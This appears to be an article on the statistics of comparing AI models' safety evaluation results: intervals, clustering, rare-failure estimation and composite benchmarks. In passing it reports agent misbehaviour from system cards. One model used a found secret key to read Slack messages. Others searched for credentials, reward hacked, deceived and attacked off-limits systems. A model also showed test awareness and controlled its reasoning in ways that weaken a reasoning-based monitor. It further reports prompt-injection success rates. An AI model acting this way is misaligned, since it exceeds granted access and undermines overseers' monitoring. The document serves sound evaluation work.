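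*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The bound applies only to failures that someone would have noticed. If the judge catches only a share *c* of failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*c* × *n*), so it doubles if the judge misses half of them (author's calculation).

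In OpenAI's coding simulation, the monitor flagged neither Astra nor Sol at severity 4, the level for behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, the upper bound on the rate of such behavior is about one in 18,000 for each model, if the monitor would recognize it (author's calculation). But the monitor has only given a 4 by mistake or in artificial tests, so nobody knows what share of real cases it would catch.

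Finding no failures in either of two models does not show that they are equally safe. If each passes 300 trials, the upper bound on each failure rate is 1%. One model's true failure rate could be 1 in 200 and the other's 1 in a million, and the first would still have a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials (author's calculation). The risk ratio is undefined when both counts are zero, but the evaluator can say, with 95% confidence in each direction, that neither model's failure rate exceeds the other's by more than 3/*n*. Whether that is close enough depends on the harm. A difference of one percentage point may be acceptable for rude replies, but not for help with a biological weapon.

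In OpenAI's workplace tests, Astra and Sol both have a 0.0% rate of destructive actions when the confirmation policy is on. Without the number of tasks, readers can't calculate a bound for either model, and 0.0% could also be a small rate rounded down.

### The gap depends on the number of attempts

A model that fails with probability *p* on a single attempt has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ of failing at least once in *k* attempts. This formula gives these results for two models, one with twice the *p* of the other (author's calculations).

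| Attempts | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.2% | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 points | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 23.3 points | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | almost 0 | 1.0 |

The difference peaks at 25 points after about 700 attempts and then shrinks toward zero, because an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds against both models. But the safer model stays safer at any number of attempts, as long as the failure probability for each model is the same on every prompt.

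Real prompts vary, which is how Models X and Y changed places in the earlier example of repeated attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that failure probabilities across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. Its average is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and a small *α* means that most prompts almost never produce a failure. After many attempts, the share of prompts with at least one failure is approximately

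1 − *C* × *N*^(−*α*)

where *N* is the number of attempts and *C* depends on *α* and *β*. The larger *α* is, the faster failures spread to new prompts.

Suppose Model R has *α* = 1 and *β* = 99, and Model S has *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 4.9. R fails on 1% of single attempts and S on 2%. The next table uses the exact version of the formula (author's calculations).

| Attempts per prompt | Model R: prompts with a failure | Model S: prompts with a failure |
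|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| 1,000 | 91.0% | 41.8% |

S looks less safe until the 17th attempt and much safer after that. Like Model Y, it fails mainly on a few weak prompts.

Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal between two ways of attacking GPT-4.1-mini. One had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but the other overtook it by 15 attempts. They also used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

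The ranking of two models can reverse in the same way. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they first generated one answer from each model by choosing the most likely word at each step, then drew 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer | Requests with a harmful answer: 10,000 answers |
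|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With a few random answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request. Sampling one answer per request could barely separate the last four models, since 0.3% is one request and 1.6% is five.

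A success rate over many attempts doesn't determine the rate for a single attempt. On 1,810 attacks that the testing company Gray Swan hid in material an agent reads, OpenAI reports an estimated success rate over 15 attempts of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, the rates per attempt would be 0.6% and 2.1%. If attacks always succeeded in some scenarios and never in the rest, the rates per attempt would be 8.5% and 27.0%. From the 15-attempt figures alone, Astra could therefore be the more vulnerable model on a single attempt, at 8.5% against 2.1% for Sol (author's calculations). OpenAI's chart also shows the rates for 1 and 10 attempts, which readers need to rule this out.

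### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts will find none 95% of the time (author's calculation). Angell and colleagues get around this with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity, draw answers from that version, and give each harmful answer a weight to correct for how much likelier the adjustment made it:

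estimate = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(answer) ÷ *q*(answer)] × *h*(answer)

Here *k* is the number of answers, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version give that answer, and *h* is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful, and each counts as *p*/*q* = 1/2,000 of a failure. The original's estimated failure rate is therefore 100/2,000 ÷ 500, or 0.01% (author's calculation).

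The unsafe version must still resemble the original, or a few answers with very large importance weights will dominate the estimate. The method keeps the two models close by mixing their word probabilities or by letting the original take over partway through an answer. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

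A precise estimate of how often a model fails applies only to the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of nearly every request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. Comparing two models therefore requires many wordings of each request and an accurate estimate for each wording.

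### Few cases, and the judge's rarest labels

Tail measures depend on a small number of responses, and on labels that the judge rarely gives and evaluators have had little chance to check. The difference between A's ten severe responses and B's two had a p-value of about 0.04. If a reviewer rescored just one of A's ten as a 2, the p-value would rise to about 0.07 (author's calculation).

Repeated sampling makes at least one false alarm per request more likely. Consider a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, an excellent rate by ordinary standards. If a model that never fails answered each request 10,000 times, the judge would still flag at least one answer for 63% of requests (author's calculation). Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors can distort their estimates. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms on its answers were rarer than one in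 10,000, but the rate could differ between models.

These cases are also few enough for people to check. That would mean reading about 90 responses for two models in *SHARP*, and 107 for OpenAI's severity-3 flags. The reviewers shouldn't know which model produced a response. They should also read a random sample of the responses the judge didn't flag, as when estimating its error rates.

Small counts leave uncertainty even after review, so the ratio needs an interval. A's rate of severe responses is five times B's, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 23 (author's calculation). To narrow the interval, an evaluator has to collect more severe failures, either by running more prompts or by choosing prompts more likely to provoke them. Choosing such prompts requires fewer runs, but the resulting rates no longer describe ordinary use.

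## Putting a confidence interval on the difference

Any effect size would come out somewhat different if the evaluation were run again, so a comparison needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two models. Many reports give only a separate error bar for each model. Readers then check whether the bars overlap, which is a poor way to judge whether the models differ.

### Why separate error bars mislead

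Suppose an older model fails 100 of 1,000 prompts and a newer model fails 70 of a different 1,000. The 95% intervals for their failure rates are 8.1% to 11.9% and 5.4% to 8.6%. These intervals overlap, yet the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points and excludes zero (author's calculation).

The two models could only be equally safe if the older one had been unlucky, the newer one lucky, or both. It is unlikely that both were far off in opposite directions at once, so the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two models' standard errors:

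SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If both models have a standard error of *s*, the difference is significant once it exceeds 2.77*s*, but the 95% error bars overlap until the difference reaches 3.92*s*. Arawjo (2026) notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that two 95% bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

Bars of one standard error cause the opposite mistake, because they stop overlapping at a gap of 2*s*, where the p-value is still about 0.16 (author's calculation). Each bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, though readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. According to Arawjo, AI developers who publish error bars mostly use this kind, often without saying so. Anthropic said that the bars on one of its charts came from "bootstrap sampling within problems" but not whether they showed standard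 errors or confidence intervals.

### What matched prompts add

For model evaluations, much of the advice in use today goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at Anthropic. It treats the prompts in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have used. When both models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends subtracting their scores prompt by prompt and calculating the interval from those differences. The variance of a single difference is

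Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

where *A* and *B* are the two models' scores on a random prompt. The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is positive if the models tend to do badly on the same prompts. Dividing the variance by the number of prompts and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average difference.

In Miller's example, both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/12, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The covariance is then 1/24, and matching reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/9. Without matching, the evaluator would need 50% more prompts to get the same precision.

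The gain can be much larger for failure rates. In this example, the two models from above answer the same 1,000 prompts. They still fail 100 and 70 of them, and only the number that both fail changes (author's calculations).

| Prompts both models fail | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 points | 0.5 to 5.5 points |
| 7 (expected if failures are unrelated) | 1.25 points | 0.6 to 5.4 points |
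| 35 | 1.00 points | 1.0 to 5.0 points |
| 60 | 0.70 points | 1.6 to 4.4 points |
| 70 | 0.54 points | 1.9 to 4.1 points |

With 60 shared failures, an unmatched comparison would need more than three times as many prompts to be as precise. Matching makes the interval wider only if the models tend to fail on different prompts, as in the first row.

Readers can't work out the matched interval from two separate failure rates. Miller therefore asks for a table with each difference, its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. For pass-or-fail scores, readers can work out the interval if the report also gives the number of prompts that both models failed.

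### When ten attempts are not ten independent results

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes a browser test in which an attacker has planted instructions in web content. The test has 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each, or 1,100 in total. Without additional safeguards, 29 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, a rate of 2.64%. All 29 were in ten scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the successes would have fallen in about 26 scenarios (author's calculation).

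Treating the attempts as independent gives a standard error of

√(0.0264 × 0.9736/1,100) ≈ 0.48 points

This is too small, because ten attempts at a scenario that never works provide little more information than the first few. It is better to calculate a success rate for each of the 110 scenarios and use the spread of those rates. Anthropic doesn't publish how the 29 successes were divided among the ten scenarios, but the possible divisions put limits on that spread (author's calculations).

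| Assumption | Standard error | 95% interval for Fable 5.1's rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,100 attempts independent | 0.48 points | 1.7% to 3.6% |
| Successes divided as evenly as possible | 0.80 points | 1.1% to 4.2% |
| Successes divided as unevenly as possible | 1.30 points | 0.1% to 5.2% |

The attempts at one scenario form a cluster, a group of scores that tend to resemble each other. Miller gives a general formula for the standard error of a matched difference with clusters:

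SE = (1/*n*) × √[Σ (sum of (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*) within a cluster)²]

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *dᵢ* is the difference between the models on prompt *i*, *d̄* is the average difference, and Σ sums over the clusters. Deviations within a cluster are added before squaring, so the standard error is larger when they have the same sign. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error of a model's score.

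A simpler formula, the design effect, is useful for planning. It is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of scores per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. In the browser test, the design effect is at least 2.7, so the 1,100 attempts are worth at most about 400 independent ones (author's calculation).

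The larger standard error is the better guide for people who read a safety report, because they want to know about web pages that aren't in the test. Using it still assumes that those pages resemble the ones tested, and one could object that the 110 scenarios were hand-picked, not randomly sampled. If the question is only how often attacks succeed in these exact scenarios, the only uncertainty comes from repeating the attempts, and the standard error is about 0.4 points (author's calculation, with successes divided evenly).

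### The bootstrap, step by step

For effect sizes such as risk ratios or tail averages, the bootstrap is often easier than a formula. For the browser test, an evaluator would:

1. Draw 110 scenarios at random from the original 110, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each scenario drawn, keep all the attempts by both models.
3. Calculate the effect size from this new set.
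4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times and sort the results. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

For Fable 5.1 alone, about 95% of the new sets would contain between 5 and 16 scenarios in which an attack succeeded, counting repeats. With about three successes in each of those scenarios, the model's rate would range from roughly 1.3% to 4.2% (author's calculation). Drawing single attempts instead of whole scenarios would wrongly treat the attempts as independent, and drawing scenarios separately for each model would lose the benefit of matching.

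The evaluator has to find the right cluster, which is not always obvious. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied math problems generated from templates and first treated each template as a separate source. Many templates came from the same original questions, so Qiu had to redo the analysis with those questions as the sources.

Recent safety papers use matched bootstraps, but not always with the right clusters. In *Think Before You Code*, Tan, Wang and Tan (2026) tested whether models that write code would follow an instruction to include an offensive word. They used 10,000 matched resamples to compare simpler prompts with a method that makes the model check for harmful content first. The 820 items in one of their test sets are 164 programming tasks with five different words each, but they resampled items instead of tasks. If *ρ* were 0.5, their intervals would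 need to be about 1.7 times as wide (author's calculation). Their main results would probably still hold, because the differences are large. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of answers that were correct, free of the offensive word and accompanied by a warning rose from 2% to 64%.

### Is Fable 5.1 less safe than Opus 5 in the browser?

Attacks succeeded in 2.09% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 (about 23 of 1,100), and the successes were in seven scenarios. Opus 5 therefore looks 0.55 percentage points safer than Fable 5.1. The card gives no interval for this difference and doesn't report which scenarios the two models had in common. The next table shows how much the overlap matters, with each model's successes divided as evenly as possible (author's calculations).

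| Assumption | Standard error | 95% interval for Opus 5's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 0.65 points | −0.7 to 1.8 points |
| No scenarios in common | 1.16 points | −1.7 to 2.8 points |
| All seven of Opus 5's scenarios among Fable 5.1's ten | 0.44 points | −0.3 to 1.4 points |

All three intervals include zero. An interval could exclude zero only if the two models had almost the same number of successes in every scenario.

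Counting scenarios instead of attempts gives a firmer answer. McNemar's test ignores scenarios in which attacks worked against both models or neither, and checks whether the rest are split more unevenly than chance would explain. Its p-value here is at least 0.25, regardless of how many scenarios had successful attacks against both models. Against Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in 18 scenarios. If the ten scenarios in which they succeeded against Fable 5.1 were all among those 18, the p-value for the improvement would be 0.008. With no overlap, it would be 0.19 (author's calculations), so the same published totals could be strong or weak evidence of progress.

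Some of the Fable 5.1 results also come from an older model, which answered in its place when a safety filter flagged a request. This happened in about 16% of attempts, which account for 21 of the 29 successes. The success rate was about 12% when an older model answered and 0.9% otherwise (author's calculation). The 2.64% is therefore the success rate against the product that users would get without the extra safeguards, not against Fable 5.1 alone.

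A separate test of computer use has 14 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Attacks succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. Anthropic treats this difference as noise, and the distribution of successes across scenarios supports that. All five successes against Opus 5 were in one scenario, while the two against Fable 5.1 were in two different scenarios, so the model that looks safer by successful attempts looks less safe by the number of scenarios with a success.

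### Small samples and few clusters

The usual formulas assume that averages over repeated evaluations follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this by simulating evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for one model contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. It contained the true score less often with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals had the same problem. Matched and clustered comparisons were also unreliable in small samples.

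The usual formula breaks down most clearly when a model has no failures, because it then gives that model's failure rate a standard error of zero. If one model fails 3 of 30 prompts and another fails none, the formula gives an interval of −0.7 to 20.7 points for the difference, as if the second model's failure rate were known exactly. Newcombe's 1998 interval, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a better option, runs from −3.1 to 25.6 points (author's calculations).

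For a single failure rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which common software includes. For differences, they prefer Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about how likely each failure rate is and update it with the data. Their default assumption, that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely, is strange for rare harms because a model that passes 100 prompts out of 100 still gets an average estimated failure rate of about 1% (author's calculation). They also generated many of their simulated scores from this assumption, which favors their method. When they tried other assumptions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

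Using many prompts doesn't help if they come from few clusters. In Qiu's study, a model answered 100 math problems. Its score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws of problems when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. The usual interval was about equally wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%, still short of 95%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. With 40 programming tasks from two software projects, resampling projects gave 53% coverage.

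Qiu estimates *ρ* from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same test, and widens the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for scores based on single attempts. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage was as low as 76%, so an evaluator who reports failures over many attempts should check the method before relying on it. These tests measured the capability of one model at a time. For a difference between two models, *ρ* should come from the prompt-by-prompt differences, and it may be smaller because the effect of a scenario that is hard for both models partly cancels out.

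### Comparing many models at once

With 20 models there are 190 pairs. If all the models were equally safe, about 9 or 10 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance (author's calculation). A common remedy is Holm's method, which sorts the p-values of all *k* comparisons from lowest to highest. It compares the lowest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't low enough. Tan and colleagues used it for 288 comparisons, of which 258 remained significant.

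Chandrahas applied the same method to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, three were not significant after correcting for all 36 pairs. Each would have been significant without the correction (author's calculation). The scores for individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas couldn't run a matched analysis, which might have separated more of the models.

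Matching made a large difference in a safety study with the same problem. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, used Aymara AI to test 20 models on 226 prompts in ten areas, such as misinformation and self-harm. Average failure rates ranged from 13.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 47.6% for Command R. An analysis of variance, which tests whether all the averages could be equal, gave a p-value of 0.04. But Tukey's test, which compares every pair of models and corrects for the number of comparisons, found no significant difference between any two.

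These results are consistent. The overall test can detect that 20 averages vary more than chance would explain, even if no single gap is large enough to be significant among 190 pairwise comparisons. Contreras attributes the lack of significant pairs to having only ten scores per model, one for each area.

The choice of analysis matters at least as much. The areas differed in difficulty, with an average failure rate of 4% for misinformation and 76% for privacy and impersonation. The significance tests treated this variation as noise, although every model faced the same areas. Under that analysis, two models had to differ by about 41 points to be significantly different, but the largest gap was 34. Comparing the models within each area lowers the threshold to about 21 points, which roughly 30 of the 190 pairs exceed (author's calculations from the published averages and test results). These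 results are approximate because scores vary more in some areas than in others, but the data do seem to separate the safest models from the least safe ones.

An evaluator who compares a new model with five older ones can use 99% intervals, which keep the chance of finding any difference where none exists to at most 5%. This correction has to account for every comparison made, including those left out of the report. It is unnecessary if the evaluator named one comparison in advance as the main one.

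### "Safer by at least *d*" and "no worse than *d*"

An evaluator can use a confidence interval to test any proposed difference, not only zero, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. The evaluator chooses a margin, *d*, and compares it with the interval for how much safer the newer model is.

| Claim about the newer model | What the interval must show |
|---|---|
| Safer | Lower end above 0 |
| Safer by at least *d* | Lower end above *d* |
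| Less safe by no more than *d* | Lower end above −*d* |
| Equally safe to within *d* | Both ends between −*d* and *d* |

Suppose one model fails 100 of 1,000 prompts and another fails 70 of the same prompts, with 60 failures in common. The estimated difference is 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.4. This interval supports the claim that the second model is safer by at least one point, but not the claim that it is safer by at least two.

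Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that one is no worse than the other. In the browser test, Opus 5's advantage over Fable 5.1 was not significant, but it could be as large as 1.4 points even in the table's most precise case, so the data can't support a claim that Fable 5.1 is at most one point less safe. Fable 5.1 would meet a three-point margin in every row of that table, but the same margin would accept a model that fails 5.1% of the time as a substitute for one that fails 2.1% of the time. For rare failures, a margin on the risk ratio, such as "at most 1.5 times as many failures", is usually easier to defend.

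The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the scores, because afterwards they can always pick one just outside the interval. The margin should depend on how much extra harm would be acceptable, not on how precise the test is.

### Choosing the number of prompts

To plan for a 95% interval that extends *h* on either side of the estimate, the evaluator needs

*n* = (1.96/*h*)² × Var(*A* − *B*)

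prompts, where the variance comes from an earlier comparison or a small trial run. For clustered prompts, this number has to be multiplied by the design effect. Here are the requirements for an interval of one point on either side, based on the models with failure rates of 10% and 7% (author's calculations).

| Design | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | about 6,000 |
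| Same prompts, with 6% failed by both models | about 1,900 |
| Same prompts, but ten per scenario with *ρ* = 0.2 | about 5,300, from 530 scenarios |

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many prompts. Miller bases the number of questions on the smallest difference the evaluation should detect. With a variance of 1/9, as in the earlier example, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points requires about 969 questions. An interval of three points on either side would need only about 474, but with that many questions the evaluation would miss a true three-point difference about half the time (author's calculation).

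Running each prompt several times helps only up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to about 6.6 (author's calculation). Miller also advises against making the model's word choices less random just to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior being studied.

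New scenarios usually narrow the interval more than extra prompts from old ones. In Qiu's math test, *ρ* was 0.74, and doubling the problems per template from five to ten reduced the typical error by only about 2%. On the browser test, an interval of half a point on either side of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would require between 330 and 2,300 scenarios with ten attempts each, depending on how much the models' weak scenarios overlap (author's calculation). Anthropic could calculate that overlap from the scores it already has.

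## When one headline number misleads, and what to publish beside it

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a single page of the main safety results, the *Safety overview* (2026). It says that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior" as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is accurate, but the page doesn't give the counts, and "roughly half" could also describe 5,000 flags compared with 10,000. The system card reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

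### The same comparison in every measure

The next table applies each measure to the AI monitor's severe (severity 3 or above) and mild (severity 1 or 2) flags on these 54,218 tasks (author's calculations).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio for severe flags, Astra ÷ Sol | 0.47, or 53% fewer |
| Risk difference for severe flags | 0.072 percentage points, or one flag fewer per 1,390 tasks |
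| Risk ratio for flags of any severity | 0.70, or 30% fewer |
| Cohen's *d* | about 0.15 |
| Hodges-Lehmann shift | 0 |
| Probability of superiority | 0.53 |
| Average over the worst 1% of tasks | 2.06 for Astra, 2.13 for Sol |
| First-order dominance | Astra is ahead at severity 1 or above and at severity 3 or above |

OpenAI could truthfully have written "53% fewer severe flags" or "a 53% chance of being safer", and the two would have left very different impressions. Both numbers are 53 by coincidence. If the models were equally safe, the first would be 0% and the second 50%.

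The two figures also describe different parts of the data. The probability of superiority depends almost entirely on mild flags because severe ones are so rare. If the severe counts were swapped, giving Astra 73 and Sol 34, the probability would still round to 0.53. For the actual severe flags alone, it is 0.5004 (author's calculations). The Hodges-Lehmann shift is zero because about 69% of pairs tie with no flag on either side.

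The difference in average severity isn't in the table because OpenAI reports severities 1 and 2 only as a combined figure. Astra's average could be anywhere from 0.08 points higher than Sol's (if all of Astra's mild flags were at severity 2 and all of Sol's at severity 1) to 0.26 points lower (if the reverse were true). If the mild flags split the same way for both models, which is the assumption behind the *d* in the table, Astra's average is 0.06 to 0.12 points lower. The tail averages assume that at least 1% of each model's tasks were at severity 2 (author's calculations).

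The combined figure also prevents a full check for dominance, because readers can't compare the models at severity 2 or above. Sol could be ahead there only if Astra's mild flags were considerably more serious on average than Sol's. For example, if half of Astra's mild flags were at severity 2, fewer than 35% of Sol's could be. At the two thresholds readers can check, the evidence is strong enough to establish dominance (smallest *t* = 3.8, author's calculations).

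The 95% interval for the risk ratio, 0.31 to 0.70, does not account for any clustering of tasks by employee or project. But clustering would have to multiply the variance by about 3.5 before the interval included 1 (author's calculations). The monitor almost certainly gives Astra fewer severe flags on tasks like these, but it is harder to say whether Astra behaves better by the same factor.

### What readers of the headline don't learn

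OpenAI sorts the flags into 11 categories. Astra had fewer flags than Sol for deception, concealed uncertainty, moving data out without permission, and reward hacking, but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In one of the severe cases OpenAI describes, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret key in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. A company that gives agents access to its servers may care more about this category than about the total.

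Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often, on 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so awareness expressed in the reasoning doesn't explain the gap. The check can't detect awareness that is missing from the written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does.

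OpenAI puts more weight on a different check. It showed a judge model the original run of a task beside Astra's simulated run and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The simulation is evidently realistic, but the judge compared the runs afterwards, so its mistakes are only indirect evidence about what Astra noticed while working.

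A bigger weakness is that the monitor relies on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's is less incriminating. The one-page summary mentions this change two points below the headline result but doesn't connect it to the flag count.

The simulation is also narrower than "54,000 coding tasks" suggests. For each task, another model simulated the output of the tools. OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had the new model produce only the final turn, so misbehavior that builds up over a long session had little chance to appear. Because the tasks came from its own staff, OpenAI regards the result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company.

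The choice of test can change the headline number more than the choice of measure does. Sol's failure rate was 2.1 times Astra's in the coding simulation. In a test of whether models respect warnings and access restrictions, the rates at the highest reasoning effort were 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra, a ratio of 3.4 (author's calculation). In a set of very hard hacking exercises, Sol attacked an off-limits system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, so the ratio has no finite value. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving a number for the smallest of these differences in its summary.

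### Averages across several benchmarks

Many headline numbers combine several tests. HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, averages five benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute collected HELM Safety scores for six models in November 2025. The next table shows these scores converted to a scale from 0 (safest) to 1 (most harmful), along with the average of the four benchmarks other than HarmBench, which tests whether models go along with harmful requests (author's calculations).

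| Model | Average of all five | HarmBench | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Grok-4 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The average ranks the models almost exactly as HarmBench does, but it understates how far apart they are on that benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 0.27 apart on HarmBench and level on everything else, so their averages differ by only 0.06.

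The other benchmarks add little because they have become too easy. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited a later release of HELM Safety with 81 models. On three of the four refusal datasets, the models passed 92% to 94% of prompts on average, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. Only the fourth, HarmBench, still separated the models, with an average pass rate of 67%.

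HarmBench is itself a mixture. About a quarter of the prompts in the audit (100 of 398) ask for copyrighted text, and whether a model reproduces a text depends mostly on what it memorized in training. When Stewart and colleagues predicted which prompts each model would pass, assuming three separate abilities (one for copyright and two for other kinds of request) gave a lower error than assuming one, with a log loss of 0.26 instead of 0.32. A model that went from always reproducing copyrighted text to never doing so would improve its HarmBench score by 0.25 and its HELM average by 0.05 (author's calculation), without refusing any more dangerous requests. The 0.05 gain is nearly the whole gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

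Mixing abilities in one score can also create apparent differences between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their overall HarmBench ability, the two groups still differed on 13 prompts. Matching them separately on each of the three abilities reduced this to one prompt. Some of the original differences may still have been real.

### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

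On HELM, models rank in broadly the same order of safety across benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found less agreement between benchmarks. It tested six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that add steps to how a model answers, such as splitting a question among several copies of it.

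Across 60,112 scored answers, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation and the choice of model only 1.5%. The benchmark figure mostly reflects that some benchmarks are harder for every model, which doesn't change a ranking. Rankings can change when different models do well on different benchmarks, and this explained 1.9% of the variation. Since that is more than the 1.5%, a model's lead on one benchmark is weak evidence of its place on another.

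In one small experiment with five models, GPT-5.2 had the highest failure rate on multiple-choice questions for bias (10.0%) but the lowest for sycophancy (42.9%). I would not rely much on this example.

The bias result comes from 12 failures in 120 answers, compared with 4 for the best model. On the full set of 500 sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 failed less often than GPT-5.2 (51.0% compared with 57.5%).

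The example does show how one benchmark can have most of the influence on an average. The five models' failure rates spanned 42 points on sycophancy but only 7 on bias, so sycophancy would largely decide the ranking in a plain average of the two, even though both have equal weight (author's calculation).

Gringras estimates the reliability of a composite score at 0.251. A reliability of 1 would mean that the models keep their relative positions under other benchmarks and scaffolds, and 0 would mean that their positions are pure chance. The 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879 because the estimate rests on only five models. An earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), estimated the reliability at 0.000 and said that rankings "reverse completely", a claim the revised paper drops.

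Gringras concludes that a single composite score shouldn't decide whether a developer deploys a model. The interval supports that as a precaution, but it doesn't show that composites are useless, because it is consistent with both a worthless composite and a very good one. Adding tests would improve reliability only to a limited extent, since the predicted reliability with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds is 0.51.

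Averaging over models also hides changes. With the scaffold that splits up questions, the pooled sycophancy rate barely changed, from 66.2% to 65.8%. But Opus 4.6's rate rose from 51.0% to 67.8%, and Llama 4's fell from 89.0% to 70.2%. Gringras therefore recommends publishing a grid of rates, with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each way of deploying the model.

### Three traits behind eight benchmarks

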